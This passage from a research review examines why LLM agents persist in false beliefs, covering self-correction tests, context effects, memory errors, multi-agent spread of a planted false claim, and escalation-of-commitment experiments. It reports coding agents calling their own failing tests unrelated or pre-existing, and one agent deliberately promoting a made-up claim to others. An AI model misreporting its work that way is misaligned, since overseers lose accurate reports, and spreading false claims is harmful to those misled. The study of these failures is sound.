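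A simpler explanation is that the model lacks the information needed to detect the error. Its first answer was already the best it could produce, and rereading it adds no information.

The third possibility is that the checker shares the author's blind spots. A model that misread a chart the first time may misread it in the same way when it checks, even though another model of similar ability would read it correctly. The three explanations make different predictions about an error that a model has made itself:

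| Change | Few corrections in training | Missing knowledge | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "Wait" after the error | Helps | Doesn't help | Helps little |
| Show the error to the same model as someone else's | Helps | Doesn't help | Helps little |
| Show it to a different model of similar ability | Helps | Helps only if that model knows more | Helps |

The planted errors strongly support the explanation from training data. The same model could correct the same error in another position, so knowledge can't account for the gap. More than 98 percent of Tsui's fine-tuning examples weren't about maths, yet they improved correction in maths, which suggests that the model acquired a general habit. In *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), prompting alone did little to help with failed tool calls, but training on repairs raised the share that Llama 3.1 8B repaired within five attempts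 from 6.8 to 26.4 percent.

The 76 percent reduction in Tsui's fine-tuning test, however, may overstate how much the same training would help a model with its own errors. The test used a fixed set of errors, and Kumar and colleagues' model improved on a fixed set while getting worse on the errors it made itself.

Missing knowledge and shared blind spots look more important for natural errors. Both could explain why models missed about nine in ten of their own errors when Tsui presented them as the user's. After fine-tuning, Llama still solved only 23 percent of the hardest problems when the error was in its own reply and 30 percent when it was in the user's message. Even if it had done as well with errors in its own replies as with those in the user's messages, 70 percent of these problems would have remained unsolved.

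To distinguish missing knowledge from shared blind spots, researchers would have to give one model's natural errors to a different model of similar ability. Existing experiments come close to this but don't settle the question. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school maths problems. After nine responses, the copies were right 83.0 percent of the time, compared with 76.7 percent for a single answer and 88.2 percent for a majority vote among nine independent answers. Debate therefore improved accuracy less than voting did. But voting could help only because the copies often made different mistakes, so many of the errors must have been slips rather than shared blind spots.

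*ToolRM* (2025) also indicates that a checker can be useful without being very different from the model it checks. A small Qwen3 model revised its tool calls 11.4 points more accurately with comments from a trained critic than without a critic. With an untrained critic of the same family and size, the gain was 9.4 points. However, the untrained critic was a reasoning model and the model it checked wasn't.

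Sometimes better evidence would help a checker more than better judgment. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) studied agents that had a checker review every action. Of 223 failed runs, 61 were traceable to the checker. In 43 of these it misidentified what had changed on the screen, and in 18 it identified the change correctly but misjudged whether the action had worked. With a method that highlighted the changes, misidentified changes fell to 14 of 199 failed runs and misjudged actions to 13. These counts show that a second look at a screenshot can fail for reasons that have little to do with willingness to admit a mistake, though they don't show whether the agent had misread the screen in the same way.

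Developers can address a model's habit of not correcting itself with training or a prompt to reconsider, but a model that lacks the necessary knowledge needs outside evidence. Tsui suggests passing a model's output to another agent, so that the agent reviewing an error sees it as someone else's. This should help with the habit, but it can't supply missing facts. Wang and colleagues also found teams of agents in which contrary evidence reached an agent's input and no agent mentioned it.

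### Whether a model corrects, and when

Most of these tests measure whether a model corrects an error, not how long it takes. Huang and colleagues let the model change its answer at only two points, both chosen in advance by the researchers. Kumar and colleagues allowed only one such point. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), another benchmark for tool use, gives a single score for detecting the error in a sequence of tool calls. It also includes sequences without errors, so it can penalise false alarms, but a model can't score better by noticing an error sooner.

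Asking a model to look for a mistake also removes part of the delay that matters for agents, which is the time they take to decide to look. The test then measures whether the model finds the mistake, but an agent in the middle of a task may have no prompt to check. A model could therefore do very well on a review test and still keep a false belief for a hundred steps.

Self-Correction Bench could provide correction times with little extra work, because the position of every error is known. The models had up to 1,024 tokens to continue. A model that retracts the error immediately gets the same score as one that first builds on it for 900 tokens, if both reach the right answer. Recording where the retraction begins would give a correction time in tokens. Replies that hit the limit would be censored, and replies that the model ended with the error still in place would count as declared success,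 a competing event.

Even then, the times would apply to an error that comes immediately before the text the model is writing. In an agent's run, dozens of steps may separate the error from the current text, and the agent may have written many of them assuming the false belief was true.

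## How a growing context keeps a false belief alive

As a run continues, the agent's context fills with its own earlier output. Much of that output may assume a false belief is true, while the evidence against the belief becomes a smaller part of what the model reads. The agent may therefore keep an error for a long time, even though the same model would easily catch it in a short conversation.

### Errors that lead to more errors

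Rahman and colleagues found that agents were far more likely to take a wrong step after another wrong step, but hard tasks could explain part of that pattern. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect directly by planting errors. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each assigned a number. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and almost all the models got the first turn right. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

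Sinha and colleagues then replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is right, any fall in accuracy since turn 1 must come from the length of the context. Any further fall as the share of wrong answers rises comes from the errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but still became less accurate as the history contained more errors. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of its context, which after a series of wrong answers may be another wrong answer.

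Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at tasks and not just to continue a text, or because their context no longer contained the reasoning from earlier turns.

A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Old errors no longer caused new ones in the reasoning models, but the test doesn't show that these models noticed or repaired the old errors, so the result is limited evidence about correction times.

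Asking models to recheck their total on every turn barely helped the reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better. This works because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but an agent that needs an instruction from forty steps ago would lose it.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, looked at what happens immediately after a single failed tool call. Let C be the context before the call, a the call and o the error message that follows. The corrective gain is

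G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

where π is the probability that the model writes the call. If G is positive, seeing the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call. It was negative for all six models in the study, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Given four possible calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

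To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. The call's text alone accounted for 83 percent of the effect, so the models were mostly copying the call, not misreading the error. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing its exact text with a description of the failure removed 76 percent of the effect. The models were all very small, and copying was weaker in the larger ones, so these figures may not apply to the models behind current agents.

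### Evidence that loses influence

A model can also keep a wrong answer after receiving the information it needs to correct it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits complete instructions into pieces and has a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to have 60. If the piece about melting comes last, a model that has already answered "three hours" has to abandon its answer, because the right one is five.

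Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance was on average 39 percent lower when the models received an instruction in parts than when they received it all at once. The models' best runs were only 16 percent worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on their own wrong answers.

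They also tried repeating the user's information, with these average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

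The final message in the last row contains the same information as the single message in the second row, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in the last row. The model had all the facts together at the end of its context, so the difference probably comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own answers.

Reasoning models kept about as much of their single-message performance as the other models did, with 64 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 61 percent for DeepSeek-R1. This is compatible with the result from Sinha and colleagues, because their task only required a model to continue correctly from a wrong total, while the split conversations required it to give up an assumption it had already used. Laban and colleagues also point out that the reasoning models wrote longer replies, which tend to contain more assumptions.

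Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the cause, arguing in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models misunderstand what the user wants and haven't lost any ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) provide evidence in *Found in Conversation* that the ability is still there. They trained models to behave the same way when an instruction is split across several messages as when they see it in full. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. The training needed no stronger model as a teacher, so most of the loss came from how the models handled the conversation rather than from a lack of knowledge.

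Some newer models are also more stable without such special training. *MIRAGE* (2026, not the MIRAGE-Bench described earlier) tests whether personal assistants still use the right evidence from their history as the state of the conversation changes. It reports that GPT-5 did so in all three states in 76 of 100 cases. GPT-5's retention score was 94.0 percent, compared with 73.9 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

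Stronger models still have trouble with very long histories. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents work through up to 40 programming tasks or 20 assistant tasks in one session, with the conversation and the agent's files carried over between tasks. They compared the results with running the same tasks in separate sessions. With a 200,000-token context and summaries replacing older material, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did almost as well as in separate sessions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average.

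Froger and colleagues then enlarged the context to a million tokens, so that agents on the programming tasks could keep up to 900,000 tokens of their original history. All three models did worse than in separate sessions. GPT-5.4 fell by 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 by 7.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 15.1. Keeping all the evidence in the context therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false beliefs, because agents also put less work into each task in a shared session, producing 20 to 60 percent fewer output tokens even at the smaller context size.

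### Errors in memory, notes and files

Some harnesses give the agent a short written memory in place of its full history, and a model rewrites this memory after every step. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, describe the update as

pₜ = f(g, pₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where p is the memory, g the current subtask, a the last action and o the new observation. A false claim in the old memory is part of the input for the new one, so it can survive long after the observation that led to it has gone.

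Choi and colleagues followed two false claims through one run of an agent built on Llama 3.2 3B. The old memory recorded that the agent was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The new observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The update corrected the location but kept the false claim about the pot.

In later updates, the claim about the pot persisted despite repeated observations that the pot was empty. The claim then became vague and finally disappeared, but the memory never recorded that the pot was empty. Meanwhile, the false location came back, even though the agent was still in the kitchen. A study that checked only whether a false claim was still present would count the disappearance of the claim about the pot as a correction. It might also record a quick recovery for the location and leave out the error's return.

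This is a single run of a small model, and the researchers chose the run because of what it showed. It establishes that such errors can happen but not how often they do. Choi and colleagues also tried four additions to the agent's training. The best one, which trained the model to predict rewards related to progress, raised success on unfamiliar household tasks from 92.5 to 95.5 percent. They didn't measure whether it made false claims disappear sooner.

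Errors can also return when an agent meets the same task again. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) examined 185 mistakes from three benchmarks. When an ordinary agent had repaired a mistake by retrying, the repair held at the second encounter in 52.4 percent of cases and through the third in 42.9 percent. With a method that kept a lesson from each repair, the figures were 76.9 and 67.3 percent. Some of the ordinary agent's repairs were probably lucky, so it couldn't reliably repeat them.

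Written lessons don't always have this effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents use what they have stored from earlier tasks by altering either the raw histories of successful attempts or the short lessons drawn from past attempts. Removing the raw histories or replacing them with irrelevant ones usually made agents much less successful. Replacing the lessons with irrelevant advice, or even strings of symbols, usually made almost no difference.

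The pattern also appeared with stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. In a system that stored only lessons, deleting them lowered success, but corrupting their content had little effect, so distraction by the raw histories doesn't fully explain the pattern. One cause is that many lessons were too vague to guide an action, and another is that the models gave more weight to the immediate context than to retrieved material.

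This result suggests that a false general lesson may do little harm, but a note correcting an earlier mistake may not help much if the context still contains many steps based on that mistake. It is uncertain how far the result extends to such notes, because the lessons were mostly general advice about a kind of task, and a specific fact, such as the name of a server, is easier to act on. The agent in KEEPER also had no raw history to use instead.

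An agent can store a false belief in a program as well as in words. In one of the shared sessions that Froger and colleagues studied, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed in the agent's home directory, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more than 130 contacts. Across 1,574 runs with scripts of this general kind, agents succeeded in 77.2 percent of those where the script had a fixed limit and 86.7 percent of those where it checked that it had fetched everything. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

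An assumption written into a script can outlast the task in which the agent made it. If researchers stop timing at the end of each task, they will record one long error as several short ones. The agent may also have no reason to restate the belief, since it only has to run the script.

Training in long sessions can make agents check more. Froger and colleagues trained Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, on series of six assistant tasks that followed a long history of both successes and failures. Before this training, the model solved 20.2 percentage points fewer programming tasks in shared sessions than in separate ones. Afterwards the gap was 6.0 points, although the training had included no programming. Training on the same tasks in isolation left the gap at 21.9 points. The model trained in long sessions spent an average of 2.7 turns per programming task on testing, compared with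 about 1.1 for both the original model and the one trained on isolated tasks.

Most of the accuracy gain came from exposure to long histories. Training on single tasks that each followed a long history reduced the gap to 6.3 points, though the agent wrote much more to achieve this.

### Other agents that repeat the claim

When several agents work together, one agent's false belief can come back to it from the others and look like evidence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, studied this in groups of six agents. They instructed one agent to promote a made-up claim, for instance that an invented product belonged to a certain category, and gave the other five no instruction to favour it.

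In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a simulated web, read messages from their neighbours, and then accepted the claim, rejected it or said they were uncertain. They then updated their private memories. Any agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find in the next round. In this way, one source could turn into several that looked independent.

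The researchers tested 540 such claims on ten models. When they simply asked a model about the claims, it accepted at most 9.1 percent. After ten rounds, the five ordinary agents accepted far more. Acceptance averaged 35.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 50.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 94.5 percent for Qwen3-32B across three network layouts. It also stayed high when ordinary agents published nothing, so the promoter's messages and articles were enough to spread a claim.

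Yu and colleagues then removed the promoting agent after round 5 but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. In tests with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, acceptance five rounds later had changed by less than one percentage point. For many claims, the agents had no information with which to correct themselves, because the background pages never mentioned the invented things. But the four Qwen3 models also accepted 82.4 percent of the claims that the researchers had classed as impossible, which general knowledge should have been enough to reject.

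The corrections provide a better test of whether a belief survives contrary evidence. Without any correction, 84.4 percent of the ordinary agents accepted the claim at the end. Adding refuting articles from round 6 onward reduced this to 57.1 percent, and sending every agent a correction still left 27.8 percent accepting the claim. The direct message may have worked better because an agent might never find the articles in its search results. A general reminder to think independently, in place from the start, lowered acceptance only to 79.7 percent.

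The experiment relied on agents to report whether they accepted the false claim, and no further task depended on their acceptance. It also began with deliberate deception, and an agent that makes an honest mistake may defend it less persistently. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often false beliefs spread in ordinary teams of agents, but it shows that removing the source of a false claim may not be enough once other agents have stored it.

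### Clearing the error or clearing the evidence

Old errors in the context can cause harm, but deleting them doesn't always help. It did help in the adding task, where Sinha and colleagues showed models only the latest turns. But when Gumaan deleted a failed call and let the model try again, the deletion restored the context in which the model had chosen that call. The small models then repeated exactly the same call 2.6 times as often as when the failure stayed in the context.

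A record of failure can also help an agent find another approach. *LEAF* (2026) tested agents that control robots and can try again after failing. In 20 percent of the cases where the failure had a single cause, the agent succeeded only if it kept the history of its earlier attempts. In 1 percent, it succeeded only without that history.

The contents of an agent's record matter as much as whether the agent keeps it. Pakhomov and colleagues found that a note correcting a stored error helped agents, while rewriting the history as though the error had never happened made them do worse. In a further experiment, they tested the parts of the note separately. The full note, which identified the mistaken action and gave the right value, raised the share of remaining items that agents got right by 16.5 percentage points compared with the unedited history. The right value alone raised it by 11.7 points,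 and a note that only identified the error had no clear effect.

Summarizing involves the same choice, but the model writing the summary may not know which claims are false. Leaving out a false claim may end the error, but keeping it and dropping the observation against it removes the agent's best chance of noticing. In OS-RecoveryEval, for example, no agent recovered at depth 25, by which point the screenshot showing the error had left the context.

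Frequent summaries also discard useful information. When Froger and colleagues reduced the context to 32,000 tokens on the assistant tasks, success in separate sessions fell by 2 to 12 percentage points. Two of the three models wrote more in shared sessions than in separate ones, because they had to work out again what the summaries had left out. A harness could limit this damage by storing a reference to the supporting observation next to each claim in a summary. The agent could then recheck the source before relying on the claim.

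## Commitment to earlier plans and conclusions

An agent can keep a false belief even when it has just read clear evidence against it. It interprets the new observation to fit what it has already decided, or ignores it. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) uses the term premature commitment for cases where settling on one interpretation early prevents an agent from making a revision it needs.

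In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) separated commitment from the effects of a long context. They took cases in which an agent in a simulated household had ignored something it had just seen, and cut its history to the last two turns. The agent still ignored the observation in 95 percent of cases. The researchers had selected the cases for this behaviour, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents ignore observations in general. But if a crowded context had been the main cause, shortening it should have corrected the behaviour in most cases.

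### Belief inertia in household agents

Wang, Leong and colleagues describe ignoring observations as the main failure in unsuccessful runs on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. In one example, an agent sees a knife on a table, reasons that it still needs to find a knife, and searches elsewhere.

To find out what an agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to its history h, such as whether the key was in the box. They then read the scores ℓ that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the history, so they subtracted the result for the same question q with no history:

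β(h, q) = [ℓ(yes | h, q) − ℓ(no | h, q)] − [ℓ(yes | q) − ℓ(no | q)]

Multiplying β by 1 if the true answer is yes and by −1 if it is no gives a value that is positive for a correct belief and negative for a false one. The magnitude of this value roughly measures confidence. In a check on 100 cases, the probe's output matched the agent's next piece of reasoning 96 percent of the time when that reasoning implied "no" and 92 percent of the time when it implied "yes".

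The researchers then probed 100 cases of neglect at three moments. Before the agent acted, its belief was close to neutral. Once it had chosen an action but not yet seen the result, the belief was strongly wrong. After the agent read the result, the belief moved slightly towards the truth but remained wrong. A wrong belief at the end is unsurprising in cases chosen for neglect, so the timing is more informative. The false belief arose when the agent chose its action, so it was only one step old when the evidence arrived.

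Adding a correct description of the household to the history corrected the agents' beliefs and clearly raised their success rate. The agents were therefore able to finish many of these tasks, although the description may also have contained other useful facts.

Wang, Leong and colleagues also built a remedy called Estimate-Verify-Update. After each action, the agent writes down what it expected, compares this with what it observed, and rewrites a short description of the situation that replaces most of its history. The agent repeats this at every step, whereas a single reminder may fade within a few turns. These are the success rates in settings that the agents hadn't met in training:

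| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on examples | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

Across the paper's comparisons, the average gain was about 3 percentage points for prompting and 10 for training. DeepSeek's gain on ALFWorld was about three of 134 tasks, so the evidence for the prompt alone is weak. Extra thinking doesn't seem to explain the gain. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to reflect several times instead, it used more tokens and succeeded in only 46.3 percent of tasks.

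The prompt shows the agent the observation before asking what it had expected, so the agent could adjust its expectation to fit. The study reports success rates but not how long each false belief lasted. The small Qwen model finished in fewer turns on average (18.2, down from 20.4), which could be due to faster correction or to something else.

### Explaining the evidence away

Agents also discount evidence in more realistic work. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents that added features to a program in stages. In 367 stages the agent finished with one of its own tests failing, and in 321 of these (87.5 percent) it said that the failure was unrelated or had existed before. Some of these explanations may have been right, but a problem that existed before the current stage may still be the agent's own mistake from an earlier one. In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failed stage,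 agents did not notice the earlier error.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) altered the data behind biology questions. Harmless changes, such as shuffling gene order, affected answers no more than rerunning the agent did. When the researchers removed the evidence for the original answer, agents built on Claude still earned 77 percent of the credit for giving it, although they had noticed that the evidence was gone. Agents often kept the original answer even when the evidence was reversed. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established biology, but most of the runs that kept the answer never mentioned a conflict.

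*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count, from more than 25,000 runs of agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. A language model labelled the steps in the agents' reasoning. In 68 percent of runs the agent gathered a result and went on without using it, and it revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 percent. In 71 percent it never updated a belief, but this isn't an error rate, since an agent that starts with the right belief may have nothing to update.

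### The human research

Psychologists have studied similar behaviour in people since the 1970s. Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief after its support has collapsed. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues gave participants invented scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then told them the scores were invented. Participants given high scores still rated their own ability higher than participants given low scores did. Escalation of commitment, which Barry Staw described in 1976, is the tendency to put more resources into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. Staw's participants played a company executive who divided research money between two divisions. They were most likely to keep funding a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

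Véronique De Keyser and David Woods studied a related problem, fixation errors, among people who run hazardous systems such as nuclear power plants. An operator makes a fixation error by failing to revise an assessment of a changing situation as evidence against it builds up. The operator may consider only one explanation, consider every explanation except the right one, or insist that nothing is wrong. Often the fixation ended only when someone who had taken no part in the original diagnosis entered the control room and read the same instruments.

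### Which parallels hold in models

The closest test of belief perseverance is *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), which withdraws some of the evidence for a model's answer. In some cases the remaining evidence still supports the answer, so a model can't do well by always changing its mind or by never changing it. The biology questions test something similar, but a model may know those answers from its training and not need the data.

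Seeing its own earlier answer also makes a model less likely to change it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that, after receiving advice, models changed their answer in 17.2 percent of cases when they could see their initial answer and in 33.2 percent when they couldn't.

Several studies support having a fresh observer check an agent's work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judged an action more leniently in the conversation that had produced it than in a new one. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that a separate critic raised success rates by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.9 to 6.6 on another, while asking agents to recheck their own finished work brought limited gains for its cost. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting,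 Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers repaired something in 15 percent of its rejections, compared with 43 percent for a reviewer from a different model family.

These reviewers mostly saw finished answers or single actions, whereas operators in an emergency have to revise a diagnosis while the situation changes. Testing that in agents would mean bringing a new model into a run partway through.

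### Escalation of commitment

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted Staw's experiment for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and ran 6,500 trials in four versions.

| Version | Trials | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 2,000 | The model divides $20 million between two divisions, one of which it or a predecessor funded earlier | A failing division got $4.65 million if the model had chosen it and $5.18 million if a predecessor had |
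| Adviser | 2,000 | A vice-president proposes where to invest next | The model endorsed more money for a failing division in 0 of 500 trials |
| Pair | 500 | Two agents discuss the decision for three rounds | They escalated in 46.2% of trials with one agent in charge and 99.2% as equals |
| Personal stake | 2,000 | The model plays an executive whose career and savings depend on a failing division | The division got 69% of the money on average |

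As an investor, the model didn't escalate its commitment to failing divisions. It gave about $14 million to divisions that had done well and about $5 million to those that had done badly. It also gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen itself than to one it hadn't chosen, the reverse of Staw's result.

The adviser results are harder to interpret. The model supported moving the money to the other division in only 12.6 percent of trials after a failure, but in 85.8 percent after a success. A sensible adviser would support the move more often after a failure, which raises doubts about how the researchers coded support.

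The 99.2 percent for equal pairs would be important if it held up, because developers often add a second agent to catch mistakes. But the paper's figures are inconsistent. The average share of money that went to the consumer division in each condition is identical to the escalation rate. These shares would imply an overall average of about 73 percent, while the paper gives 48.7 percent. The result needs a replication before anyone relies on it.

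In the last version, the executive had championed the failing division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce, and had a child's tuition to pay. The model gave that division at least 60 percent of the money in 97 percent of trials. Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split but didn't test the same decision without the personal pressures. The model may also have been predicting what such a character would do. Few agents get instructions like these, although a harness prompt could similarly describe an agent as having championed a project for years.

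Other tests of the sunk-cost effect have produced conflicting results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no effect in gpt-oss-120b under any condition, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs. In such tests the earlier investment is usually a sentence in the prompt, so they are weak evidence of how an agent behaves after building on a mistake for eighty steps.

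### Persisting with a goal

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models a game that other researchers had designed to study persistence in people. The player fills fishing nets, each with a single kind of sea animal. Every turn offers three kinds in different amounts, and switching to another kind loses whatever is already in the net. The offers change over time, so giving up a half-full net is sometimes better.

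The researchers calculated each player's indifference point, which is how much better switching has to be before the player is as likely to switch as to stay. It is 0 for an ideal player, positive for one who persists too long and negative for one who gives up too soon.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
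| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Fewer than people |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up its first choice of animal in only 10 of 40 games, and once in each. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments to imitate people, gave up too readily. The models differ from each other much more than the most humanlike ones differ from people, so a result from one model, such as o4-mini in the investment study, may not apply to another.

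The game measures persistence with a goal and doesn't involve a false belief. The player can see every offer, and may know that another animal is the better choice and still not switch.

### Beliefs that an observation can overturn

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, describe a system that stores an agent's beliefs about its environment outside the language model, in a form that a later observation can contradict:

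C ∧ A ⇒ Y

If condition C holds and the agent takes action A, it should observe result Y. For example, if the agent is holding the blue key, operating the door should open it.

The system predicts the result of each action before the agent takes it. When a prediction is wrong, the system forms hypotheses and tests them against later events or in its own experiments. On most tasks, a hypothesis can guide the agent's plans only after it has held in at least two episodes and with at least two different sets of objects. If a counterexample appears, the system narrows the rule to the conditions the evidence still supports. A rule with too little support left loses its influence but can regain it. The system retires a rule when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

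Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a blue key opened a door for 20 episodes and a green key opened it from then on, without announcement. In one series they describe in detail, the blue-key rule failed at the first decision of episode 21 and again at the first decision of episode 22. The system then discarded the old evidence and abandoned the belief, one episode after the change. The agent began to succeed again two episodes later, in episode 24, and an experiment confirmed the green-key rule in episode 26. This is a single illustrative case, but few studies of agents allow such a complete timeline.

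In the two main versions of the test, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 with EvoBelief solved 70 percent of episodes before the switch and 88 percent after it. The same agent without learned rules solved 1 of 240 episodes. The gap is large because both versions require a step the model doesn't predict. In an easier version, the success rates after the switch were 78 percent with EvoBelief and 50 percent without learned rules. On household tasks, where the rules never changed, the rates were 66.4 and 42.5 percent.

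These comparisons measure the whole system. The researchers also tested it without learned rules, without experiments and without the requirement for independent confirmation, but they report no test in which it never retired its rules. The contribution of dropping stale beliefs is therefore unknown. The format also requires someone to specify what the agent should observe. For example, "Alex Turner has my question" would become testable only with an addition such as "and will reply within ten turns".

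Linking beliefs to evidence doesn't guarantee that an agent will weigh the evidence fairly. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes another system that ties every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. Every hypothesis that the agent initially gave a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent's initial confidence may have been justified, or the agent may have interpreted the results in favour of what it already believed.

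### When persistence is right

Persistence is often right, since an agent that drops its plan at every odd reading will finish nothing. In the fishing game, GPT-5 persisted too long and filled 5 percent fewer nets than people, while Centaur gave up too soon and filled 48 percent fewer. Centaur also chose worse alternatives when it switched, which explains part of its low score. Ignoring criticism can protect right answers too. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a model reviewing its own work rejected 18 correct answers. It left 15 of them unchanged, and the three it changed all became wrong.

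EvoBelief had the same problem. An early version learned which soil nutrients made plants grow, but dropped the correct rule when nothing grew, even though there may have been no seed in the soil. This was one of three faults that left the agent unable to complete any of its six tasks. The revised version counts a missing plant as a counterexample only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough. In the final tests, it set aside 35 observations that the early version would have counted against a rule.

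A made-up example shows how much one odd reading should count. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure of a belief, and that odd readings turn up 5 percent of the time if the belief is true and 50 percent if it is false. After one odd reading, the probability that the belief is true is

(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66

The agent should keep the belief for now, but it has good reason to check. After a second, independent odd reading, the probability that the belief is true falls to 0.16, and the agent should drop it. The household agents had no reason to wait, because the simulation's reports were reliable and seeing the knife once was enough evidence.

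An agent may appear settled on a plan or conclusion, but that doesn't show whether it is right to persist. Mehta and Datta ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the model's internal activity across runs at the fourth step. The agent behaved more consistently on questions where this activity was more similar across runs, but the average similarity was 0.93 for questions it consistently got wrong and 0.90 for those it usually got right.

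## False beliefs in long-running shops and games

Agents that run a shop or play a video game for days have far more time to build on a false belief than agents in most experiments. The developers of several such projects have published parts of their logs. These are uneven, and many errors have no recorded start or end, but they give some idea of how long an agent can stay wrong when nobody intervenes.

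### Misread deliveries in Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on running a simulated vending machine. The main agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and set prices. It instructed a second agent, which did the physical work. A run could last 2,000 messages, and most took five to ten hours of real time. The main agent could read only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it looked up.

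Runs that failed usually went wrong in the same way. The supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. It told the second agent to stock the machine and got an error. It treated the error as a sign of a much bigger problem instead of waiting for the email announcing the delivery or checking its storage again.

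| Agent | False belief | Evidence against it | What ended it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A system failure has destroyed the business | The daily fee continued | Nothing before the run ended | At least 886 messages |
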